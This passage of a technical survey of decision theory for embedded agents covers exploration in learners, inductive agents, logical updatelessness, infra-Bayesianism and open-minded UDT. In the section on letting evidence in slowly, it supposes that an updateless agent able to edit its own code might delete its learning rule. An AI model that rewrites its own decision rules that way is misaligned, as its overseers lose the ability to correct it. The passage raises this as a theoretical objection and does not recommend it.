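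Exploration also misleads an agent that others can predict, as in the example of the security guard. Suppose the agent receives the value of the bill it takes, plus $100 times the market's probability that it will take the $5. With ε at 1%, an agent that takes the $5 except when exploring earns about $104 a day, and one that takes the $10 except when exploring earns about $11. But the agent's choice on a given day cannot change the market's probability, which is no different on days when the agent explores. Under either policy, taking the $10 earns $5 more that day, so the agent learns to take the $10. This is in effect Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent does.

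In the cosmic ray problem, an agent can choose wrongly even with accurate statistics. It can go left, for a utility of 0, or right, for a utility of 10. One time in a million, a cosmic ray scrambles its circuits, which makes it go right and reduces its utility by 1,000. If the agent otherwise goes left, it goes right only when a ray hits. Its expected utility conditional on going right is then −990, so it keeps going left. Exploring once in a billion choices hardly helps, because rays would still cause 1,000 of every 1,001 trips to the right. Going right looks better only if fewer than 1% of those trips involve a ray, so the agent would have to explore about once in every 10,000 choices.

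A CDT agent goes right, because going right does not cause cosmic rays. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* nevertheless defends conditional expectations, arguing that a bookmaker can take money from any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from them. Suppose the utility of the right path is changed to −10, so that a CDT agent also goes left unless a ray hits it or, far more rarely, it explores. Before the choice, the bookmaker offers a bet that costs the agent $1 if it goes right and pays it $2 if it goes right because of a ray. The agent accepts, since a ray is nearly always the cause when it goes right. During the choice, the bookmaker offers a second bet that pays the agent 10 cents if it goes right and costs it $2 if it goes right because of a ray. The CDT agent imagines going right, still gives the ray a probability of one in a million, and accepts again. It now loses 90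 cents whenever it goes right, with or without a ray, and gains nothing when it goes left.

An EDT agent turns down the 10 cents and avoids the loss. But when the right path is worth 10, the same way of estimating keeps the agent from ever finding out that the path is safe. The bets show that the CDT agent is inconsistent, but not that the EDT agent's estimate is a good guide to action. Troll Bridge is another reason to doubt that it is.

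### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the difficulty by never asking what an untaken action would have earned. Their "boundedly rational inductive agent" faces an endless series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

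1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, over these tests, the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In the five-and-ten problem, one hypothesis always recommends the $10 bill and predicts a reward of $10. This prediction is correct whenever the agent tests it, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimate is at least $10, and its rewards can match this estimate only if it takes the $10 almost every time. Similar reasoning shows that the agent learns to take the 50 cents in the adversarial offer and one box in Newcomb's problem. If no fast program can predict distant binary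 digits of π, the agent also learns to assign a value of 50 cents to a bet that pays $1 if such a digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0.

Such agents are computable. In each round the hypotheses bid in an auction, and none can bid more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also receives an allowance that shrinks each round but sums to infinity, so even one with a terrible record eventually gets another chance. In one scheme, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. The first hypothesis receives about 14 over a million rounds, enough to pay for 14 tests in which it bids 1, the maximum reward, and earns nothing.

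The agent therefore still explores, though less and less often, and a single test could be catastrophic. It is guaranteed to behave well only in the limit. It also pursues only the reward in the current round, so it has no reason to pay Omega after losing the coin toss. When two of these agents play the same game repeatedly, they can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself. They can learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where some standard learning methods always end in defection, but they aren't guaranteed to.

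### Counterfactual mugging on a digit of π

An agent that can estimate mathematical facts may sometimes do better by acting as if it had not yet learned them. Suppose Omega runs the $10 and $100 version of counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and asks the agent to pay if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, Omega can find out whether the agent would have paid by running the agent's program with the false result that the digit is odd.

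Before calculating the digit, an agent that thinks odd and even equally likely values a policy of paying at $45, as with a fair coin. It then calculates that the digit is odd and hears Omega's request. Ordinary UDT does not recommend paying, because a prior that obeys the laws of probability gave the odd digit a probability of 1 from the start, and by that prior a policy of paying was always worth −$10. To justify paying, the agent has to consult the beliefs it held before the calculation. As with a biased coin, it should pay if those beliefs gave an odd digit a probability below 10/11.

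One could reasonably stop short of this and build an agent that is updateless about its observations but not about its calculations. Thinking clearly would then never count against it, and muggings of this kind may be rare. An agent that expects a mugging could also commit itself before doing the calculation. But an agent that wants to do this does not trust its own later choices, which is the problem updateless theories were meant to solve. More ordinary cases, similar to Alice's card game, also arise whenever an agent does better if others cannot infer what it has worked out.

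### Going back to earlier beliefs

An agent that updates on neither its observations nor its calculations is logically updateless. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists several unsolved problems, including how to make the most obvious version of this idea work. Demski and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the prior, because a logical inductor's first beliefs are nearly arbitrary. If its first price for an odd digit were 99 cents, a policy of paying would be worth −$8.90, and the agent would refuse for no good reason. The inductor's later beliefs are more sensible, but once it has run long enough to calculate the digit, an agent relying on them would also refuse.

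*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a compromise in which the agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses its prices to choose a policy for acting on the results of a longer run. In the mugging, the early price of an odd digit might be about 50 cents, and the agent would choose to pay regardless of what the longer calculation showed. In other problems it would choose to rely on that calculation. It is hard to decide how long the first run should be, because too short a run gives arbitrary prices and too long a run reveals the digit. The proposal's author did not expect it to yield the insights of a real solution. Another proposal, *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, relies on a theory of logical counterfactuals, which nobody has yet.

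Even with a sensible starting point, it is unclear what the agent's policy should respond to. An ordinary policy assigns an action to each observation, but an agent that thinks for another hour changes its beliefs without observing anything. Treating the theorems it has proved as its observation would leave out its guesses and partial inferences. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete list of prices as its observation, so a policy assigns an action to every possible price list.

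UDT then needs a probability for each price list the agent might come to have. On any given day, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence stating all those prices is far longer than any sentence on the list, so the inductor has no price for it. For example, if today's list covers 1,000 sentences of 100 symbols each, a sentence stating the whole list takes at least 100,000 symbols.

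Martín Soto and Demski worked on logical updatelessness in 2023. They found extra conditions on a logical inductor that let them define a version of UDT, but Demski and colleagues later judged it not very good. Soto told Dai at the time that he and Demski had run into several of the problems on Dai's list, including how to define logical counterfactuals.

Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction, which Demski and colleagues describe, deals with the problem of size. It keeps a logical inductor's prices for "small" sentences, apart from some rounding, and sets new prices for "large" ones, including those that describe whole price lists. If the agent supposes that tomorrow's list will be L, its probability for any sentence φ must equal the price of φ in L. Today's probability must also be the average of tomorrow's possible prices:

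P(φ) = Σ_L P(tomorrow's list is L) · L(φ).

Suppose a share in "the digit is odd" costs 50 cents today and will cost either 90 or 40 cents tomorrow. The agent must then give the higher price a probability of 0.2 and the lower price 0.8, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. Tomorrow it can treat the new price list as the kind of observation UDT needs and update on it by Bayes' rule, although it has only thought for another day.

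These conditions also allow some useless solutions. For example, an agent could be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, and so give any change probability zero. UDT must also estimate what would follow from sentences such as "I pay if my price list is L", which are large too. Soto suggested also requiring an agent to believe each instance of a general statement at least as strongly as the statement itself, however long the instance is. Demski and colleagues conjecture that conditions like these would be enough to adapt UDT 1.0 to logical uncertainty, but they have not proved it.

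### Agents that can predict their equals

Earlier research at MIRI avoided logical uncertainty by letting agents consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that could not be built. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein developed the idea. The oracle answers questions about what any program will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. If it always gave a definite, correct answer, there would be a contradiction, because a program could ask what it was about to output and then output something else. A reflective oracle avoids this by sometimes answering at random. An agent can ask it whether a program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must answer correctly if the true probability is above or below p, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

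In one version of the adversarial offer, the box holds $1 if a separate run of the agent's program, with its own random draws, takes the 50 cents. The agent asks the oracle whether that run is more than 50% likely to take the 50 cents, and takes the box if the answer is yes. If the oracle answers at random, with a 50% chance of yes, each run has exactly a 50% chance of taking the 50 cents. The box is then worth 50 cents on average, and either answer is acceptable.

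With a reflective oracle, a Bayesian agent can consider hypotheses about itself and about other agents as capable as it is, which AIXI cannot do. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski compares this ability to prophecy and notes that such computation does not appear feasible in our universe. He adds that trusting another agent is easy if you can foresee everything it will do, so reflective oracles do not explain how you could trust an agent whose actions you cannot work out in detail.

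## Deciding by the worst case when no model fits: infra-Bayesianism

A reflective oracle would let an agent consider hypotheses that include agents as powerful as itself, but nobody can build one. Without one, an agent that is smaller than its world has no hypothesis that describes the world exactly. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how such an agent should learn and act. The agent's hypotheses leave parts of the world unspecified, and it plans for the worst case they allow. Vanessa Kosoy developed the theory with Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, in a series of posts that began with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020).

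### Hypotheses that leave things open

The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume realizability, which means that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. If the agent gives the true hypothesis some probability at the start, its predictions will eventually match what happens. But an agent can only use hypotheses it can compute, and these may not include a true description of a world that contains the agent itself and perhaps cleverer agents. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy described Bayesian agents as having a dogmatic belief that the world is computationally simple. If that belief is false, there is no general guarantee about how well their reasoning will work.

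Kosoy's remedy is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the others follow no pattern the agent could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for all the bits, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all probability distributions in which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0. This is a credal set, a set of distributions that contains its own boundary and every mixture of its members. For a single coin toss, a credal set is a range of probabilities for heads, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

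The agent scores each policy by its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest score. This is the maximin rule. Kosoy and Appel call whatever picks the worst case "Murphy". An agent with several credal sets as hypotheses gives each one a prior probability and averages their worst cases, weighted by those probabilities. It can therefore treat its uncertainty between sets in the ordinary Bayesian way. The uncertainty inside each set, for which it has no probabilities, is called Knightian.

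Suppose a slot machine has two arms. Arm 1 pays $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays $1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change in any way within these ranges before every pull. In the worst case, arm 1 pays an average of 30 cents per pull and arm 2 pays 40 cents, so the agent pulls arm 2. It keeps doing so even if arm 1 starts to look better, because under its hypothesis the results of past pulls don't narrow the range of probabilities for the next one.

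### Keeping track of the other branches

A maximin agent gets into trouble if it updates in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set. Kosoy and Appel illustrate this with two environments. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent does not know which environment it is in and has no probabilities for them. Its four policies have these expected rewards:

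| If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "tails" | Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say "heads" | Say "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "heads" | Say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | Say "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best policy is to always say "tails". If the coin lands heads and the agent forgets about the tails branch, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

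The solution is to carry forward each environment's expected reward from the tails branch, which is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in the first environment and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in the second. Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in the first and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in the second. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the toss, so the agent says "tails".

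Each member of the agent's set therefore needs two parts. One is a probability distribution μ multiplied by a weight λ, which covers the branches that are still open. The other is a constant b, which records the value of the branches that have closed. Together they assign a reward function f the value

λ · E_μ(f) + b.

An infradistribution is, in simple terms, a set of such pairs, and the value of f is the lowest that any pair gives. After an observation, the agent restricts λμ in each pair to the branches that fit what it saw, adds the expected reward of the other branches to b, and rescales the whole set. If the set contains only one distribution, this is Bayes' rule. A later post in the series, *Belief functions and decision theory*, proves that an agent that updates this way stays dynamically consistent, meaning that it ranks its options after an observation exactly as it would have ranked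 them before.

However, the agent must know its own utility function and what it would have done in the other branches in order to update. If it would have said "heads" on tails, the two constants would be 0 and 0.25, and it should then say "heads" on heads too. Filan asked what this means for someone who converts to infra-Bayesianism at 40. Kosoy's first thought was that they should pick the policy that would have been best from birth, given the foolish things they had already done.

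### Newcomb's problem with Murphy

An ordinary environment responds to what the agent does, whereas Omega responds to the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel bridge this gap by giving the agent a hypothesis that contains one environment for each forecast Omega might make. The agent has no probabilities for the forecasts, so Murphy picks one. They then add a rule that an agent which acts contrary to the forecast receives infinite utility, an outcome they call Nirvana. The payoffs in Newcomb's problem become:

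| | Omega forecast one box | Omega forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | Infinite |
| Take both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 |

Murphy chooses the worst outcome for the agent, so it never picks a forecast that will turn out wrong. The worst case is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box. The dominance argument for two-boxing no longer applies, because neither action is better in both columns.

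Assuming Nirvana after a wrong forecast conflicts with nothing the agent will ever see, since a perfect predictor makes no mistakes. Kosoy later found a more natural way to express the idea, in which the hypothesis allows no outcome after a wrong forecast. The minimum over an empty set of outcomes counts as infinite, so the agent chooses as before. Brittany Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a version in which probabilities may add up to less than one, and the missing part represents a contradiction.

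Counterfactual mugging shows how the method works together with the update. In the version where Omega asks for $10 on heads and may give $100 on tails, the tails branch contributes ½ × $100 = $50 if Omega forecast that the agent would pay, and nothing otherwise. When the coin lands heads, paying is worth $50 − ½ × $10 = $45 if Omega forecast that the agent would pay, and an infinite amount if it forecast that the agent would refuse. Refusing is worth an infinite amount if Omega forecast that the agent would pay, and $0 if it forecast that the agent would refuse. The worst case is therefore $45 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent pays. Kosoy has also outlined an agent that treats a computer as part of its environment and learns mathematical facts by running programs on it. She thinks it could handle a mugging that depends on a calculation.

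The infra-Bayesian agent also handles XOR blackmail correctly. Gelb sets the chance of termites at 1%. A policy of paying the blackmailer then has an expected cost of $10,990, compared with $10,000 for a policy of refusing, so the agent refuses.

*Belief functions and decision theory* gives a more general result. If the agent knows how outcomes depend on its policy, it can choose the policy that UDT 1.1 would. If it has a set of possible accounts of this dependence, it can choose the policy with the best worst case across the set. The theorem requires that changing what the policy does in the distant future has little effect now. For example, it covers an Omega that fills the box only if the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not an Omega that requires one-boxing forever.

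The post calls handing the agent the right hypothesis "cheating, in a sense", and says the more interesting question is whether the agent could learn it from experience. Infra-Bayesianism adds most to earlier work on this question. Kosoy told Filan that nobody had fully formalised UDT before. That understates the existing definitions for single-player problems, but they do not explain how an agent could find out which problem it is in. If an infra-Bayesian agent faces the same problem repeatedly, its prior includes the right hypothesis, and the problem meets a condition called pseudocausality, then the agent will do as well as UDT in the long run.

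### Forecasts that nobody can test

Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor does not always meet this condition. In the full-box version, suppose the agent would take only the large box if it saw that box full, but would take both if it saw the large box empty. Murphy can still pick the forecast that the agent would take both on seeing a full box. Omega then leaves the large box empty, and the agent takes both and gets $1,000. Because the agent never sees a full box, it can't prove the forecast wrong. Its policy therefore has the same worst case as always taking both boxes, so the agent has no reason to prefer it, whereas UDT would get the million.

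The empty-box version causes no difficulty, because if the agent would leave the small box on seeing the large one empty, Omega cannot show it an empty large box without being proved wrong.

A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy P such that any policy Q is also optimal if it acts as P does in every situation Q leads to. The transparent Newcomb's problem is not pseudocausal, because always taking both boxes leads only to an empty box, where the policy that earns the million would also take both, yet always taking both earns only $1,000. The opaque Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, XOR blackmail and Death in Damascus are all pseudocausal. *Belief functions and decision theory* describes the perfect-predictor problems that are not pseudocausal as those in which the agent has to make a good situation slightly worse for that situation to arise at all.

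That description also fits Parfit's hitchhiker if the driver is infallible. Murphy can make the driver predict that the hitchhiker will not pay, and a hitchhiker left in the desert has no way to prove the prediction wrong. Kosoy suggested to Filan that pseudocausality might be a reasonable standard of fairness, under which an environment may not punish an agent for what it would do in a situation that has no chance of occurring. But the hitchhiker's problem seems fair, and it is odd that making the driver more accurate would make it unfair. The theory also does not cover the absent-minded driver problem, because it requires the agent to remember its history.

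Adding a little noise lets an infra-Bayesian agent handle transparent Newcomb. If Omega sometimes fills the large box by mistake, a wrong forecast may be exposed. Any chance of exposure deters Murphy, because exposure would give the agent infinite utility. In Gelb's version, the deterrent builds up over repeated rounds. If Omega makes this mistake 1% of the time, a policy of forecasting wrongly in every round has a 37% chance of going unexposed for 100 rounds but only a 0.004% chance for 1,000. With enough rounds, the agent's best policy is to leave the small box when the large one is full. The agent can also supply the noise itself by occasionally doing something it did not intend, or it can treat impossible situations as having an infinitely small probability. Kosoy considers both of these repairs "a little hacky".

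### What ordinary learners do

Most practical learning agents do not reason about predictors. A value-based reinforcement learner estimates the future reward of each action, corrects its estimates from experience, and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out what happens when rewards also depend on the agent's policy, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In their example, a trial of self-driving cars might find that careful driving prevents accidents and adds little travel time, but other drivers may start cutting the cars off once they learn that the cars are always careful.

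Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one where every action it takes is the best available given that this is its policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, Omega fills the opaque box with probability p, the agent's own probability of taking one box. On average, one-boxing earns 10p and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. Two-boxing is better whatever p is, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, which earns 5. But the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10, and the learner cannot settle on it.

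A learner that takes the action it estimates to be best, except when exploring, may not settle on any policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. The learner never does this, so its policy keeps changing. An agent that stops exploring could keep taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but only because it no longer learns what taking both would earn.

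These results apply only to agents that estimate the value of each action separately, so they do not cover agents that compare whole policies, as infra-Bayesian agents do.

### The first working agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes the first such agent anyone has built. The agent handles small problems with no lasting states and stores only the corner points of its infradistribution. When its set contained only one distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test environments.

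In Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10, the agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below, which was the best policy in each case. EDT would switch at the same accuracy. The agent had nothing to learn, because the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. On the slot machine with two uncertain arms, the infra-Bayesian agent did better in its worst case than Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. A Bayesian agent that spread its prior evenly over the allowed range would also have pulled arm 2, as the researchers acknowledge.

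The most informative test used a slot machine that might contain a trap. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other paid 1 with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent was not given a probability that the world was risky. The Bayesian agents below started with such a probability and always took the action that looked best. Regret is how much less an agent is expected to earn than the best policy for its world.

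| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with an accurate prior. It did much worse when most worlds were safe. Pulling the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to pulling it 99 times.

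The comparison does not include a Bayesian agent with a moderate prior, which would have had much of the same protection. The figures imply that the trap went off on about 1% of pulls, for an average loss of 10 per pull. An agent that thought there was a 5% chance of a risky world would value the higher-reward arm at 0.7 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.2, and would choose the arm worth 0.3 instead.

### How fast such an agent can learn

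The agent's regret in these experiments still grows in proportion to time, but theorists have found learners that do better. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced a setting in which each arm of a slot machine has an unknown credal set, and an adversary picks a distribution from it on every pull. The learner's regret after T pulls is T times the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis, minus its expected total reward. For a large class of problems with linear structure, Kosoy found a learner whose regret grows only as the square root of T, so its average regret per pull falls by a factor of 10 each time T rises by a factor of 100.

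Kosoy and Appel extended the theory in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which measures how much a learner can lose to hypotheses it can barely tell apart from its current model. Kosoy and Pathak then studied how much computation is needed in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). For a special case of the linear problems, they give a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of about √T, close to the best possible rate. They also show that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard.

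A simpler algorithm in their paper, with regret of about T^(2/3), shows how this kind of learning works. The learner keeps an estimate of the average outcomes that each arm allows. For each block of pulls, it plays the arm whose worst case under that estimate is best. If the block's average result falls outside the estimate, the learner enlarges the estimate. The estimate starts out too small and leaves out many bad outcomes, so the learner overrates arms until it tries them, even though it assumes the adversary will choose the worst outcome the estimate allows.

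Measuring regret against a worst-case value is a lenient standard. If the adversary doesn't choose the worst case, a learner can have no regret by this measure and still earn much less than it could have. These results also concern choices that have no lasting effect on the learner's later options.

### Pessimism and the choice of prior

Planning for the worst seems a poor policy in a mostly harmless world, and the trap experiment measures how much the agent loses by it. Defenders can reply that the worst case is only a lower bound, and that the agent is pessimistic only within each hypothesis. If its prior also includes a more specific hypothesis, such as that arm 1 always pays with a probability of 0.7, the agent can learn to exploit this when it is true. How cautious the agent is therefore depends on which hypotheses its designer includes and which uncertainties the designer puts inside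 a credal set instead of giving them probabilities, and the maximin rule doesn't determine either choice.

In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai said he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior were subjective or arbitrary. Kosoy answered that it clearly is subjective, because agents with a given prior tend to do well in the kinds of universe that the prior favours, and no prior is best in every universe. She expects theory to narrow the choice to a class of priors that differ from one another by at most a constant factor.

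### Physicalism and the monotonicity problem

The agents described so far have fixed channels for observation and action, like Alexei with his video game. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is Kosoy's attempt to describe an agent like Emmy, who is part of the physical world. Its hypotheses cover the laws of physics and which computations the world is running, including the agent's own. Kosoy discussed the theory in a second interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

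The theory appears to imply a monotonicity principle. Roughly, the agent can never consider the world worse because an additional computation runs in it. If experiences are computations, the agent could not prefer that a life of torment had never happened. Kosoy told Dai that this is a serious problem if the theory is supposed to apply to humans, and suggested three responses.

The first is to replace the mathematical step that determines which computations a physical world is running. Kosoy has not derived this step from axioms, so another version might meet her other requirements without implying monotonicity.

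Her second suggestion is to accept that humans are not physicalist agents, and to model them as infra-Bayesian agents with ordinary inputs and outputs. Such agents would still act much as UDT recommends in pseudocausal problems they can learn, but might not when trading with worlds in which they never existed. Kosoy suspects that they would always end up believing they live in some kind of simulation.

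The remaining option is to accept the principle's consequences, for example that experiences worse than death don't matter or don't exist, and that only a person's best-off copy counts. Kosoy does not like this option at all, but has not ruled it out.

Kosoy also told Dai that progress so far had strengthened her belief that the intuition behind UDT is right, even if none of the older formal versions is. Dai, who had not studied the mathematics in detail, remained sceptical. He answered that some people who had studied it were less optimistic than Kosoy, and that in his experience new problems tend to appear when a philosophical solution looks close. Kosoy's second response to the monotonicity problem would not affect the results on Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, because they do not rely on physicalism. But it would not explain how an agent should reason about itself as part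 of the physical world, which physicalism was meant to do.

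## Which prior an updateless agent should use, and how it can still learn

A UDT agent always does what is best according to its prior, so it is stuck with the prior's mistakes no matter how much evidence it sees. Several proposals try to let the agent recover from a bad prior while keeping the benefits of updatelessness.

### Paying for the same coin every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) begins with a repeated counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin once, it lands heads, and Omega asks the agent for $100. A week later Omega asks again because of the same toss, and says it will keep asking every week forever. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in each week for which it predicted the agent would have paid on heads.

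Under the prior, each week's payment has an expected value of $4,950, as in the single mugging, so a UDT agent pays every week. (Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments and that it discounts later weeks, which keeps the total finite.) After 100 weeks, the agent has paid $10,000 and knows that it will never get anything in return.

Demski suspects that many people willing to pay once would feel foolish by then, especially if Omega had used a digit of π instead of a coin. But the prior assigned the coin the correct probability, and if the first payment was correct, the arithmetic gives no reason to stop paying.

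UDT is harder to defend when the prior is wrong. Suppose the prior gives even odds to living on Earth and to living in Lizard World, where lizards reward any agent whose policy is to act updatefully. A UDT agent on Earth will refuse an ordinary, one-off mugging if the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, even after a long life in which it has never seen a lizard.

Lizard World resembles the earlier objection about No-mega, but Demski uses it to make a point about learning. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what world it is in, and a broad prior will include many strange worlds where strange policies do well. An updateful agent may also start out believing it is in Lizard World, but it can change its mind when it sees evidence against this. When people say that UDT solves counterfactual mugging, they assume that the agent has somehow learned which problem it faces and that nothing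 else in its prior interferes.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) consider an agent whose prior omits some possibilities. They distinguish learning which of several known possibilities is true from becoming aware of a new one. An open-minded updateless agent does not update on ordinary evidence. When it becomes aware of a new possibility, however, it asks what prior it should have had at the start, had it known of this possibility, and follows the policy that the revised prior favours, instead of keeping to its old plan as a closed-minded agent would.

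Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first, after predicting her policy perfectly. She gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if they crash. She assumes the opponent will choose the best reply to her policy, so she plans to dare whatever happens and expects the opponent to swerve. But the opponent dares. Only then does Alice think of a "crazy" opponent who dares whatever her policy is.

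Let p be the probability that Alice now thinks she should have assigned, at the start, to her opponent being crazy. A policy of always daring is worth −10p, because a normal opponent would swerve. A policy of swerving if the opponent dares is worth −1, because either kind of opponent would then dare. Alice should therefore swerve if p is above 1/10. If p is 1/2, she compares −5 with −1 and swerves. If p is 1/20, she compares −0.5 with −1, so she dares and crashes. An updateful Alice would swerve whatever the value of p, since she has already seen the opponent dare.

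Macé and colleagues do not settle how to choose p. A popular idea among philosophers is that discovering a new possibility should not change the relative probabilities of the old ones. If A was twice as likely as B before the discovery, it should still be twice as likely afterward. Critics reply that the discovery can be evidence about A and B.

Other agents can also exploit an open-minded agent. If p would be above 1/10, a normal opponent can dare on purpose to make Alice think of crazy opponents. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that agents would compete to shape one another's priors by acting crazy, much as they might race to make commitments first. Macé and colleagues replied that an Alice who had known of crazy opponents from the start would have wanted to swerve too. They accept the risk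 because Alice can remove it in this game only by continuing to dare, even against opponents who really are crazy.

This kind of open-mindedness does not help with the repeated mugging. The agent always knew that the coin could land either way, so it has no new possibility to consider and pays forever. Open-mindedness also does not help with Lizard World if the prior included the lizards from the beginning. Macé and colleagues would also like agents to revise their priors after discovering better principles for setting them, which might reduce the weight of Lizard World, but leave this for later work.

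### Letting the evidence in slowly

Demski's defence of open-mindedness goes further and considers an agent that eventually accepts all its evidence. Pₙ denotes the agent's beliefs after updating on everything it observed up to time n. At time t, an updateful agent uses Pₜ, while a UDT agent still uses P₀. Demski's Eventual Learning condition requires the agent to follow UDT with Pₙ as its prior, where n may lag behind t but must grow without limit.

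Suppose the agent always uses its beliefs from 52 weeks earlier as its prior. In the repeated mugging, it pays for a year, $5,200 in total, and then stops because its prior now includes the result of the toss. If Omega instead tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because its prior never includes the latest toss.

Demski has an imaginary critic object that this agent is not dynamically consistent. Before the toss, it values every payment at $4,950, including those it will later refuse to make. It would therefore like to bind itself to keep paying, and if it could edit its own code, it might delete the rule that lets it learn. The critic also rejects the alternative of keeping UDT and choosing a prior in which no branch can go on affecting another forever, because such a prior is a delusion unless there is some reason to think the world is like that. It is also an open question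 whether any prior broad enough for learning about problems such as counterfactual mugging still lets a UDT agent learn in this way.

Demski's first reply was that he knew of no theorem showing that a UDT agent would keep its own decision rule. He argued that if he could see that UDT had trouble learning, a rational agent could see it too. This reply is somewhat weaker now, because Demski and colleagues sketched such results for several versions of UDT in 2025, though only under certain conditions.

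His second reply is that an agent can doubt its prior. The critic argues that an agent must trust its prior because the prior is its best description of the world. Demski answers that Alice can reasonably trust Bob's beliefs more than her own if he is better informed, even if she cannot say what his beliefs are. In the same way, an agent can trust a prior it has not yet worked out.

Demski imagines designers who know exactly what people value and how to build a UDT agent. They have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates and cannot tell which is right, though the agent could find out. If they gave it an even mixture of the two and it never updated, it might do something catastrophic according to the correct prior. They would surely want it to learn which prior was correct. He thinks we are in a similar position, because we are still working out which prior we endorse.

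This is a good argument for learning which prior is right, but a weaker one for updating on the coin, since nobody doubts that the coin was fair. Demski himself stops short of calling Eventual Learning a requirement of rationality. A reviewer of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* held that no agent can both learn and remain perfectly updateless, and preferred an agent that is updateless about physics but learns about logic.

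### Puppies and rainbows

The same difficulty affects value learning, in which an AI starts out unsure what people want and finds out by observing them. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) asks whether an updateless AI can do this. Suppose people value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and the AI can discover which within seconds of being switched on. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, while a universe full of puppies is worth only 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Whichever one people don't value is worth nothing.

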